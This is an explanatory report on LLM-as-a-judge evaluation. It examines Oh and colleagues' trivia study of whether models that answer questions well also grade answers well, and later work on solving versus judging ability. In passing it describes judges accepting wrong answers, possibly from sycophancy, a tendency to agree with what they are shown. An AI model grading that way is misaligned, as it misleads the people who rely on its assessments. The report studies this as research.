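# The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation: do models that answer well also judge well?

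## The original paradox and the assumption behind LLM judges

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce new text. LLM-as-a-judge means using one to grade or compare the outputs of language models. The generative AI paradox in evaluation is the idea that a model may answer questions well but still be a poor judge of other models' answers to the same questions. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* after an experiment with trivia questions, taking the name from an older and broader hypothesis about generative models.

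### Why models grade models

Grading is easy when a question has one right answer with one wording, because a program can compare the response to that answer. Most of what people ask of language models has no single correct wording. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) states the difficulty formally. Let Q be a question, R a model's response, and A_Q the set of all correct answers to Q. The grader has to decide whether R belongs to A_Q, but a correct answer usually has too many paraphrases for anyone to list the whole set. Human graders can decide such cases, but they are slow and expensive.

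Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, named the practice and were the first to study it systematically. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the preferences of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 human experts, mostly graduate students. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Both figures exclude ties. Including ties and verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places lowers agreement to 66% and 63%. By either measure, GPT-4 agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with one another, and it could judge at any scale and write out its reasons.

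Researchers adopted LLM judges quickly. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked an LLM judge against human evaluation. There is also no agreed way to build an LLM judge. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, researchers typically choose the prompt, the rating scale and the judging model by intuition.

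Two choices matter most for what follows, and the first is whether the judge assesses one answer or compares two. In pointwise grading, it gives a single answer a score or a verdict such as "correct". In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off. Pairwise comparison soon requires many judgements, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (six models make 15 pairs, twenty make 190). Pointwise grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores are likely to shift more when the judging model changes. The two methods can disagree even with the same judge. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that scores one answer 5 and another 4, but doesn't prefer the first when comparing them side by side. Pairwise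 judges are also sensitive to order. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time.

The second choice is whether the judge sees a reference answer, one already known to be correct. With a reference, the judge only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, whereas in reference-free judging it has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They scored the judges' agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the reference.

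Current models do this matching well even on very hard material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models the verified answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and the models graded another model's responses correctly 96.5% of the time on average. This figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers treated the judges' verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of judge configurations agreed.

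*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference answer helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable outputs, as with a summary. Much of what people want to evaluate has no reference at all, so the judge has to rely on its own ability.

### The examiner assumption

According to Oh and colleagues, people trust models to judge without an answer key out of a habit formed with human examiners. We presume that a human examiner understands the task and could do it, and we tend to presume the same of a model examiner. A model that does the task well then looks fit to judge it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, make the converse point with an analogy: if a student cannot answer an exam question, how can we trust that student to grade the exam without an answer key?

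The assumption behind LLM judges involves two claims, that a judge needs to be able to solve the problem and that being able to solve it is enough. One can be true without the other. The student analogy and the data from Krumdick and colleagues support only the first claim. In those data, the stronger judges agreed much less with human graders on questions the judges had themselves answered wrongly. The paradox in evaluation challenges the second claim.

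For people, the second claim is close to common sense. Recognising a good solution is usually easier than producing one, so somebody who can produce it should be able to recognise it. Yet Zheng and colleagues had already found in 2023 that GPT-4 misgraded elementary mathematics problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answers it was grading misled it. In a small test of ten problems, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution that it had produced in a separate step cut them to 3. Twenty trials are few, but the last result is hard to reconcile with the examiner assumption, because GPT-4 had produced the reference itself.

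### The hypothesis of West and colleagues

The name comes from *The Generative AI Paradox: "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand"* (2023), which West, Lu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They wanted to explain why the models of the time could produce text and images that would challenge an expert, yet made mistakes that few laypeople would make. They proposed that generative models learn to reproduce expert output directly, and so acquire an ability to generate that does not depend on understanding and can exceed it. In people, basic understanding nearly always comes before the ability to produce expert work.

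To test this they needed a definition. Let t be a task, g a measure of how well someone or something generates on that task, and u a measure of how well they understand it. The hypothesis holds for t if

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In other words, a human who generates exactly as well as the model will understand better than the model does, by a margin larger than ε. ε is meant to be reasonably large, but no specific value is given.

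Understanding has no output of its own to score, so West and colleagues measured it in two ways. In *selective evaluation*, the model answers a multiple-choice version of a task that it can also do by writing its own answer. For example, with XSUM, a dataset of documents with short summaries, the model first writes a summary of a document and then, separately, has to pick the correct summary from a list of candidates. They call the ability to pick the correct answer *discrimination*.

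*Interrogative evaluation* resembles an oral examination, in which the model produces something and then answers questions about it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house, and the researchers asked how many times Bob, the architect, had sketched it. GPT-4 answered that the story mentioned one sketch. The researchers marked this wrong because the story opens with years of "sketching designs". But that phrase describes all three friends, and the story shows Bob drawing on his own only once, so the error is less clear than they suggest. The example illustrates the method but is weak evidence, because it comes from a small set of questions that they chose because the model got them wrong.

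### What they found in 2023

The selective experiments on language tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and logical inference, with 500 test examples per task. Crowd workers judged whether each generated response was acceptable. Finding a human with exactly the model's score is impractical, so West and colleagues looked for a pattern that implies the same thing, in which the model equals or beats people at generation but trails them at discrimination. At least one model showed this pattern in 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did in 7.

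The human scores for generation (g) and discrimination (u) come from different people, although the formula is written for a single person. For generation, crowd workers rated each dataset's reference answers, which other people had written earlier. For discrimination, the workers did the multiple-choice tasks themselves. The comparison also assumes, plausibly, that if people who generate worse than the model still discriminate better, people who generated equally well would discriminate better still.

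The most striking result is that GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary in XSUM fell from 100% to 19% when the researchers made the wrong options harder, while people stayed consistently accurate. The easy wrong options were summaries of unrelated documents. For the hard ones, the researchers swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text for others from the same document, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. These summaries read well but contained a subtle error. The drop was much smaller on a set of dialogues, the other dataset they treated this way.

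Part of the fall to 19% may come from a preference for GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 wrote the wrong summaries, and a human wrote the right one. In a separate comparison from the same study, crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones for their length and style. A judge with the same preference would lean towards the wrong option for reasons unrelated to the error in it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this preference from a failure to detect the swapped entities.

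In the interrogative experiments, both models often made errors when answering questions about passages they had just written, and people answered the same questions more accurately. West and colleagues assumed that people answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not measure this.

The original paper offers conjectures about the causes of the paradox and leaves them for others to test. One is that training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only as far as it helps with that. Another is that a model absorbs far more text than any person could read, so it may fall back on existing solutions where a person would have to reason.

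### A claim about models and people

The paradox is the hypothesis that models understand less well than a person who generates equally well. A model can fit this hypothesis even if it scores higher on the understanding test than on the generation test. With images, for example, the generator Midjourney produced a fitting picture for 63% of the prompts in DrawBench, a set of demanding picture descriptions. The best of the image-recognition models, which were separate systems, picked the right picture out of two in 85% of cases, and people did so in 100%. West and colleagues counted this in favour of the paradox because people were better at choosing and, they assumed, could not draw as well. They found something similar in writing under strict constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with fixed words in the third, seventh and tenth places. GPT-4 was often better at saying whether its sentence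 met the constraints than at meeting them.

Whether models choose better than they generate in absolute terms is a separate question, and the answer depends on where the wrong options come from. In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models generated several answers to each question and then picked the best, and the study compared the score of that pick with the score of an answer chosen at random. In 54 of 56 combinations of model and task, the model's pick did not score significantly better than the random one. On the trivia set TriviaQA, LLaMA-3 70B scored 64.2% with random selection and 65.3% with its own picks. The design leaves little room for improvement, though, because choosing cannot change the score when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

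Picking an answer looks much easier than writing one when the test supplies the options. Chandak and colleagues found that models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a hard question-answering benchmark, fell by more than 20% when they had to write the answer instead of selecting it. Some of the advantage of multiple choice has nothing to do with understanding. The researchers trained a small model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it scored 41% on another benchmark where guessing gives 10%. Multiple choice can therefore overstate what a model understands, which makes the models' shortfall against people in 2023 somewhat stronger evidence of weak understanding.

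Later work has found related gaps with other methods. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts they had just defined.

Oh and colleagues asked a narrower, more practical question, which is whether a model that can answer a question can also correctly grade other models' answers to it. They used solving to stand in for generation, and judging without a reference answer to stand in for understanding. They dropped the human baseline and compared two scores of the same model, so a weak grading score would count as paradoxical in their sense even if people graded no better. They examined both accuracy and what they call faithfulness, meaning whether a judge's grades are consistent with its own answer to the question.

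## What Oh and colleagues tested, and what their numbers support

Oh and colleagues presented their experiment in March 2024 at the student research workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They call it a case study, and it is small, with one set of questions and three judges.

### The experiment

The questions come from TriviaQA, a collection taken from trivia and quiz-league websites. Oh and colleagues drew 1,000 of them from a subset prepared for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), from which Wang, Cheng and colleagues had removed questions whose answers change over time or whose official answers were plainly wrong. Oh and colleagues then dropped further questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or had several possible answers, as "how" and "why" questions often do, leaving 905. They also corrected inaccurate official answers.

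Four models answered the questions: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, PaLM-2 from Google, and Vicuna-13b, a smaller open-source model. Three of the researchers compared the responses with the official answers and marked each one correct or incorrect. People find this kind of grading easy. When Wang and colleagues had two people grade the same TriviaQA responses against official answers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.97 and 1.

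GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then acted as judges, without seeing the official answers. Vicuna was only evaluated, as an example of the weaker models that researchers often want a stronger model to evaluate. Oh and colleagues gave each judge four labels ("correct", "partially correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know") and six sample questions with answers, and had it write its own rubric. The judge then received the rubric, a question and one model's answer, and had to reply with only a label. "I don't know" was for questions the judge could not answer itself.

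If a judge chose "partially correct", Oh and colleagues prompted it again to choose whether the answer was closer to correct or incorrect. They left out answers it still labelled "partially correct" and those it had labelled "I don't know". Judging accuracy is the share of the judge's remaining final labels that match the human ones.

### The case for a paradox

The table gives their results, plus a bottom row calculated for this report from the solving scores. That row shows the score a judge would get by calling every answer correct.

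| Judge | Solving | Judging GPT-3.5 | Judging GPT-4 | Judging PaLM-2 | Judging Vicuna-13b | Average judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | – | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | – | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 | – | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Always "correct" | – | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.46 | – |

Oh and colleagues report that models judge answers less accurately than they solve questions, and that they misjudge answers even to questions they have solved, where one would expect a perfect score. They conclude that the ability to generate answers does not translate directly into the ability to evaluate them. They also claim that judges are unfaithful. For example, a judge may reject a right answer that it gave itself or accept a right answer to a question it got wrong.

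### Vicuna and the missing baseline

The gap between solving and judging comes almost entirely from Vicuna's answers. Without them, GPT-3.5 averages 0.775 as a judge against 0.79 as a solver, and GPT-4 averages 0.875 against 0.88. PaLM-2 judges better than it solves even with Vicuna's answers included. Oh and colleagues acknowledge both facts when discussing the results, although they report a significant disparity in the abstract.

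A more basic problem with subtracting one score from the other is that a model with no relevant knowledge would score near zero at solving trivia questions but could score high at judging. It would only have to mark every answer correct, provided that the evaluatee is usually right. On GPT-4's answers this strategy scores about 0.88, well above GPT-3.5 (0.78) and PaLM-2 (0.79). Averaged over the same three evaluatees as each real judge, it scores 0.67 against GPT-3.5's 0.62, 0.71 against PaLM-2's 0.70, and 0.64 against GPT-4's 0.80, so only GPT-4 clearly beats it. These baselines are approximate because the real judges' scores exclude some answers.

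So comparing a model's judging score with its solving score does not show which skill is stronger. PaLM-2, which appears in the table to be the exception to the paradox, did no better than a judge that never reads the answers. The comparison also cannot test the hypothesis in *The Generative AI Paradox*, because it has no human baseline.

About 46% of Vicuna's answers were right, so a judge whose grades had no connection with the truth would score between 0.46, if it accepted every answer, and 0.54, if it rejected every answer. PaLM-2 scored 0.52, which is within this range. GPT-3.5 scored 0.33, which is too low for ignorance alone to explain unless the exclusions removed a large part of Vicuna's correct answers. Something else probably made its grades disagree with the human labels.

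One possible explanation is that the human graders and the evaluation prompt applied different standards. Vicuna often answered a question and then invented more quiz questions. Asked how many countries border the Sargasso Sea, it correctly explained that none do, then continued with the capital of the United Arab Emirates and the highest mountain in South America. The human graders counted this as correct because their rule was to ignore irrelevant text after a right answer. However, the rubric in the evaluation prompt allows "correct" only for answers that give the requested information "without unnecessary details". A judge that followed this rubric would mark down answers that the human graders had accepted, which would lower its measured accuracy.

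Extra text can also mislead a judge that has been given the official answer. Wang and colleagues gave an earlier version of GPT-3.5 the official answers to real information-seeking questions. It correctly judged 93.6% of one system's short answers, but only 69.5% of Bing Chat's longer ones. So some of the drop on Vicuna's answers may have little to do with whether the judge knew the trivia.

### Questions the judge had solved

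A better test of the accuracy claim uses only questions that the judge itself answered correctly. For these questions, Oh and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers each judge accepted and rejected. The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The true positive rate is the share of right answers the judge accepted, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejected.

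| Judge | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,361 | 228 | 102 | 221 | 77% | 86% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 1,302 | 356 | 460 | 118 | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 | 1,450 | 150 | 51 | 262 | 78% | 91% | 16% |

GPT-3.5, for example, judged 323 wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. It rejected 102 of them (32%) and accepted the other 221. PaLM-2 rejected only 16% of the wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly.

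The three accuracies are almost the same, and slightly below the 80–90% that Oh and colleagues give in their text. But agreement with the human labels, corrected for chance, differs widely, at 0.51 for GPT-4, 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for PaLM-2. The study also reports F1, which combines the share of right answers a judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. F1 does not count correctly rejected answers. PaLM-2 has the highest F1, 0.88, but a judge that called everything correct would have scored 0.91 on the same answers.

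The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to compare models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how the two rates determine the score that a judge reports. Let θ be the evaluatee's true accuracy, TPR and TNR the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and p the share of answers that the judge is expected to accept. Then

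p = TPR × θ + (1 − TNR) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers right answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it accepts. The difference in true accuracy between two evaluatees is therefore multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1 in the judge's scores. If the judge accepts everything, this factor is zero and every model gets a perfect score.

With the rates in the table, the factor is 0.58 for GPT-4, 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.07 for PaLM-2. Vicuna and GPT-4 were 42 percentage points apart as solvers. Their scores would differ by about 24 points under a judge with GPT-4's rates, 7 with GPT-3.5's and 3 with PaLM-2's. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every evaluatee and also hold for questions the judge had not solved.

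The table contains more answers judged by PaLM-2 than it should. PaLM-2 solved 66% of 905 questions, or about 597, so three evaluatees could have supplied at most about 1,792 answers for it to judge. The table contains 1,913, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The count may include PaLM-2's grades of its own answers, which the researchers also collected. That would not change the 16% true negative rate, because its own answers to questions it had solved were all correct and could only add to the first two columns. If the error lies elsewhere, that rate may be wrong.

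The low true negative rates are the study's best evidence that being able to answer a question does not guarantee being able to judge answers to it. The mismatch between the rubrics plausibly explains why judges rejected some correct answers, and GPT-4 rejected the most. But a demand for concise answers cannot explain why GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 accepted so many wrong ones.

Later work has found the same asymmetry in other judges. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, also used TriviaQA but showed the judges the official answers. Weaker judges accepted roughly as many right answers as stronger ones but rejected far fewer wrong answers. When in doubt, most judges tended to mark an answer correct. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges accepted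 over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

High raw agreement can be misleading with recent judges too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges. The best one on MT-Bench matched 84.9% of the benchmark's verdicts, but its agreement corrected for chance was only 0.51.

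GPT-4 was the best solver of the three models and by far the best at rejecting wrong answers, so the results are compatible with better solvers being better judges. Three models can hardly establish this, especially as PaLM-2 and GPT-3.5 were both close to chance. The counts do support the claim that a model can solve a question and still misjudge an answer to it, which happened in 21–23% of the judgements. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, later found rates of 14.9% to 35.2% when models compared pairs of answers.

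### Do the grades follow from what the judge knows?

To test the faithfulness claim, Oh and colleagues first looked at how the judges graded their own correct answers. They report that GPT-4 did not grade about 7.7% of these as correct, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and about 4% for PaLM-2. These contradictions count against the examiner assumption. But the percentages include grades of "partially correct" and "I don't know" as well as "incorrect", so they overstate how often a judge graded its own correct answer as incorrect.

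The 18% figure for GPT-3.5 is also inconsistent. It includes 141 grades of "I don't know", but 18% of the roughly 715 questions that GPT-3.5 solved is only 129. The numbers fit if the percentage refers to all 905 of its answers, right and wrong, since 18% of 905 is 163. In that case, some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, and a judge should reject those. If GPT-4's 7.7% is also a share of all its answers, it represents about 70 answers, fewer than the roughly 109 that GPT-4 got wrong.

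The other evidence comes from questions that the judge had answered wrongly and the evaluatee had answered correctly. GPT-3.5 accepted 118 of 161 such answers (73%), GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 (78%) and PaLM-2 accepted 296 of 332 (89%). Oh and colleagues treat a higher rate as more paradoxical, because the judge is approving an answer that it apparently could not give itself. This is a strange standard for a judge, because a perfect grader would accept all of these answers and so be rated the most unfaithful.

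A model that accepts a right answer it could not produce may simply be recognising it, as people often recognise a name they could not recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there). Nearly all the models had more trouble with questions that reversed the order in which the source text had presented the fact. These questions were no harder than the others when the models could choose from a list, so the models could recognise associations that they had failed to recall.

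A failed attempt therefore does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This shows that a model can contain the information, but not that it uses the information when prompted to grade an answer. Oh and colleagues used only one answer per question, with the models set to give their most likely response.

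Leniency would produce the same acceptance rates, and a judge can also be right by luck. PaLM-2 accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had solved, so it is not surprising that it accepted 89% of right answers to questions it had failed. Recognition is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4, which accepted only 20% of wrong answers to questions it had solved. But GPT-4 may have been more lenient on questions it had failed, and 45 answers are too few for a precise estimate.

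To separate these explanations, we would need to know what share of *wrong* answers each judge accepted on the questions it had failed. If GPT-4 accepted 78% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, it was recognising right answers, but if it accepted 78% of both, its grades carried no information. The study does not report this share, so its results on failed questions cannot show whether the judges were unfaithful, lenient or well informed. Judges also accepted wrong answers on questions they had solved, which is better evidence of unfaithfulness because they were approving answers that differed from their own correct ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that this may be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the model is shown.

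They also argue that models do not know what they do not know, because the judges seldom chose "I don't know". For Vicuna's answers, they report that GPT-3.5 chose it 0.04% of the time, PaLM-2 0.48% and GPT-4 11.8%. But 0.04% of 905 answers is less than one answer, and the figures can't all be proportions instead, because 11.8 is greater than 1. If GPT-4's figure is right, it chose "I don't know" about 107 times, and GPT-3.5 chose it 141 times for its own answers, so neither model chose it seldom.

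GPT-4's use of the "I don't know" label looks erratic. Vicuna answered two film questions by listing several possible names without choosing one. GPT-4 had answered both questions correctly, but it graded one of Vicuna's responses "incorrect" and the other "I don't know". The example supports the narrower claim that judges did not apply their rubrics consistently.

### The limits the researchers admit

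Oh and colleagues present their exploration of faithfulness as a specific example of the phenomenon, not as definitive evidence. They also point out that they tested only one task, with relatively clear-cut answers, whereas judging without a reference is mainly used for long, open-ended text. They leave it to future studies to test whether the pattern holds for other tasks and to measure more rigorously how accuracy on a task relates to performance as an evaluator.

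## The opposing case: better solvers are better judges

Someone who needs a judge usually has to choose between several models. Good solvers sometimes misjudge answers, but for this choice it matters more whether the better solver is also the better judge. Oh and colleagues tested too few judges to tell. Researchers have since compared larger groups of models and found that models that solve problems better mostly judge better too.

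### Ranking models as writers and as judges

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, call this property generation-evaluation consistency. To define it, take a set of models M, a set of instructions I and a preference oracle J, which is a judge whose verdicts count as correct. The oracle ranks the models by the quality of their responses to the instructions (R_g). The models then judge responses themselves, and their agreement with the oracle gives a second ranking (R_e). Consistency is the correlation between the two:

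c(M; J, I) = ρ(R_g, R_e)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the oracle and ranked 15 models, most of them freely downloadable. They ranked the models as writers by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to those of an older GPT-4, and as judges by how well they agreed with GPT-4o on the same pairs of responses, corrected for chance. The rank correlation between writing and judging was 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding and mostly technical instructions, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions are more open-ended.

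These correlations are very high, but they are compatible with a model solving a question and misjudging an answer to it. If every model misjudged answers to a fifth of the questions it could solve, the two rankings could still match perfectly. Liu and colleagues themselves separate their ranking-level measure from the consistency of a single model, which fails when, for example, a model rejects its own answer to a mathematics problem.

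The correlations also depend on which comparisons are included. GPT-4o judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs when its verdict changed. This removed 50.7% of the items on Arena-Hard and 58.3% on AlpacaEval. With those items included, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743. The filter is reasonable because inconsistent verdicts give no usable label. But it also removes pairs of similar quality, so the higher correlations reflect judging on the clearer cases.

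A more serious concern is that GPT-4o scored both abilities. A model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would write responses that GPT-4o rated highly and would also agree with its verdicts, so it would rank high on both abilities without being especially good at either. Liu and colleagues found signs of this bias. When they ranked models by agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second, and when they used verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

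Their other results suggest that shared taste is only part of the explanation. They built a benchmark, AlignEval, that ranks models solely by how well they judge 2,671 pairs of responses. They compared its rankings of 23 models with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. The correlation was 0.856 when GPT-4o's verdicts were the standard for judging and 0.885 when Claude's were. It was still 0.813 when they scored the same models' judging against human preferences from a dataset called HelpSteer3, so that people supplied the standard for both writing and judging.

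Much of this correlation comes from the difference between strong and weak models. Among the top ten models in Chatbot Arena, the published scores give a correlation of only 0.36 with GPT-4o's verdicts, 0.47 with Claude's and 0.19 with HelpSteer3. Qwen-2.5-72B is tenth in the Arena but third as a judge by either version of AlignEval. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and some are close together in the Arena. Still, people normally choose a judge from the best models available, and within that group a model's rank as a writer is a much weaker predictor of how well it judges.

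### Is checking easier than producing?

There is also an argument from principle for trusting good solvers. If checking a solution is easier than producing one, a model that can solve a problem should be more than able to check a solution to it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives factorisation as an example, along with convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics in which a solution can come with a certificate proving that no better one exists.

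The argument works for factorisation because checking the factors is a different and shorter task than finding them. Many questions have no such check. To grade the answer that no country borders the Sargasso Sea, a judge has to know whether any country does, which is the original question. The judge may still have some advantage, because Calderon and colleagues found that a model can recognise a fact it failed to recall, but recognising an answer does not verify it the way multiplying 83 by 97 verifies a factorisation.

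Even when a shorter check exists, a model may not use it. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare their result with the answer they were grading. Such a judge will reject correct answers whenever its own solution is wrong. On hard problems, judges made a detected solving mistake in 39.1% of the cases where they rejected a correct answer. This supports the claim that a judge needs to be able to solve the problem, but most of these wrongful rejections showed no detected solving mistake, so something else must have caused many of them.

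### Where solving ability predicts judging ability

Zhou and colleagues did the most detailed study of how solving ability relates to judging ability. They tested 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. To measure solving ability, they had each model answer every problem 64 times. Each model also judged a sample of answers from all the models without being given the correct answer to the problem. Where possible, half the answers in each sample were right and half were wrong.

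The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%, so the leniency that raised PaLM-2's score in the trivia experiment would not help here.

Over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relation was close to a straight line in mathematics and general knowledge. It looked different when the researchers separated problems by difficulty, defined as the average share of attempts that succeeded across all the models:

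- On medium problems, which models solved 40–50% of the time, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, solved 10–30% of the time, accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65%. In the other two domains, better solvers judged hardly any better, and in natural-language reasoning the judges did worse than chance.
- On easy problems, solved 80–90% of the time, accuracy rose steadily until the judge's own solving rate reached about 90%, and then climbed steeply. The paper's introduction describes judging on easy problems as "saturated", which does not fit this curve well.

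The flat relation on hard problems is the strongest evidence against simply picking the best solver as the judge. Zhou and colleagues show the practical effect by keeping only the answers that a judge accepts. On hard problems, filtering with GPT-4o improved the share of correct answers little more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and neither helped much.

Hardness here is relative to the models in the study, the largest of which are now far behind the best. A problem that was hard for them may be only moderately hard for a current model, so judging could improve as models do. However, the answers to be judged also come from better models, which makes judging harder.

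The study finds that a problem's difficulty mainly affects whether judges recognise right answers. They accept more right answers on easy problems, but the share of wrong answers they reject shows no consistent trend with difficulty. Whether judges detect wrong answers depends mainly on the strength of the model that wrote them. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of its solution tends to be consistent with that mistake. Weak models' solutions more often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier for the judge to detect.

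This seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, in which judges did worst on the answers of Vicuna, the weakest model. The share of correct answers explains part of the conflict. A lenient judge scores worse on a weak model's answers because more of them are wrong, even if its true positive and true negative rates stay the same. With the rates PaLM-2 had on questions it had solved, it would score about 82% on GPT-4's answers and 51% on Vicuna's, close to its actual scores of 79% and 52%.

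The same calculation cannot explain why GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged Vicuna's answers so badly. The format of the answers probably matters. The models in *Variation in Verification* wrote out their reasoning, so a judge could find contradictions in it. A trivia answer is usually just a name or number, and a wrong one looks much like a right one. Vicuna's answers were longer, but often only because of irrelevant additions, which the judges' rubric penalised. Format could therefore remove the usual advantage of judging a weak model. Testing this would require each judge's true positive and true negative rates on Vicuna's answers alone, with and without the extra text.

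### Students' mathematics

More recent models solve school mathematics almost perfectly, so it is a good place to look for judging failures that have little to do with solving. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 handwritten exam responses from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems, and another 224 solutions to the same problems from seven small models playing the role of a student. Human experts scored both sets. Four models then graded them, given the reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme.

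| Judge | Exact match, model-written | Exact match, students | Off by 2+ points, model-written | Off by 2+ points, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges matched the experts' scores less often on students' work. A second human grader re-marked 50 of the student responses, gave the same score 82% of the time, and never differed by two points or more. So the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

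Mao and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of human mistakes. They found that the models' errors formed tighter clusters than the students' did, and that a language model could predict the steps more easily. When they rewrote 72 badly graded student responses in a standard style, the grades for 89% were still off by at least two points, so untidy presentation is unlikely to be the main cause. The findings of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises partly because the comparison solutions came from small models, whose mistakes are the easiest for judges to detect.

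The individual cases suggest that Gemini had more trouble with marking than with mathematics. One student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. Gemini identified the mistake but credited the later steps and awarded 11 points out of 14, whereas the experts awarded 2. In another case, it gave full marks to a solution that reached the right area without showing the required algebra.

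A better solver would not necessarily avoid these errors, since Gemini had the correct solution and in the first case had found the mistake. It failed to match the experts' judgment of how much to deduct for a mistake. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that solving ability is not enough for grading by a human standard. It is weaker evidence on whether better solvers are better judges, because it covers only four judges and does not compare their grading with their own success on the 14 problems.

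### Judging research proposals

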